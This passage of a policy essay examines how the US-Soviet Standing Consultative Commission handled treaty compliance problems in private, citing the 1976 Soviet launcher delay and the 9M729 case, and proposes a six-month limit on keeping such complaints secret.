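Each of these changes could expose a problem that the two governments might have settled in private. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), which covers the commission's first years, credits privacy with helping "direct and frank exchanges" and describes the commission as useful in clearing up questions about compliance. The paper came from one of the two parties and gives no example of a breach that privacy helped to repair.

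An episode from the spring of 1976 supports handling compliance problems privately. The Soviet Union had to dismantle old missile launchers as it put new missile submarines into service, and it had fallen behind on 41 of them. Soviet officials admitted this in the commission. They promised to finish by 1 June 1976 and to start no sea trials of further replacement submarines before then, and they kept both promises. If the American president had publicly accused them in March, Soviet leaders might have defended the delay instead of ending it.

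Privacy also let a few officials keep a problem from everyone else. When intelligence suggested a Soviet breach, a working group of the National Security Council made recommendations and the President decided whether to raise it with Moscow, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*. A third state could not tell whether the two sides had resolved a suspected breach or the President had chosen not to raise it.

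A time limit on secrecy would preserve most of its benefit. The parties could keep a complaint secret for six months, after which both would have to publish what it was about and whether they had resolved it. The public would have learned of the Soviet launchers as a problem already fixed, much as it did when the Carter administration disclosed the episode in 1978. The United States first raised the 9M729 with Russia in May 2013, so the public would have learned of that complaint in November. The State Department published its finding eight months after that, and the additional secrecy did not bring Russia back into compliance.

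Some repairs take longer than six months, and the parties could allow an extension if they disclosed publicly that the complaint was still open. A time limit works less well if the government that discovers a breach would rather protect its partner, because it could mention the problem informally or say nothing, and the six months would never begin. Other countries would then find out about the breach only if someone else had a seismometer, a meter or a witness in the right place.
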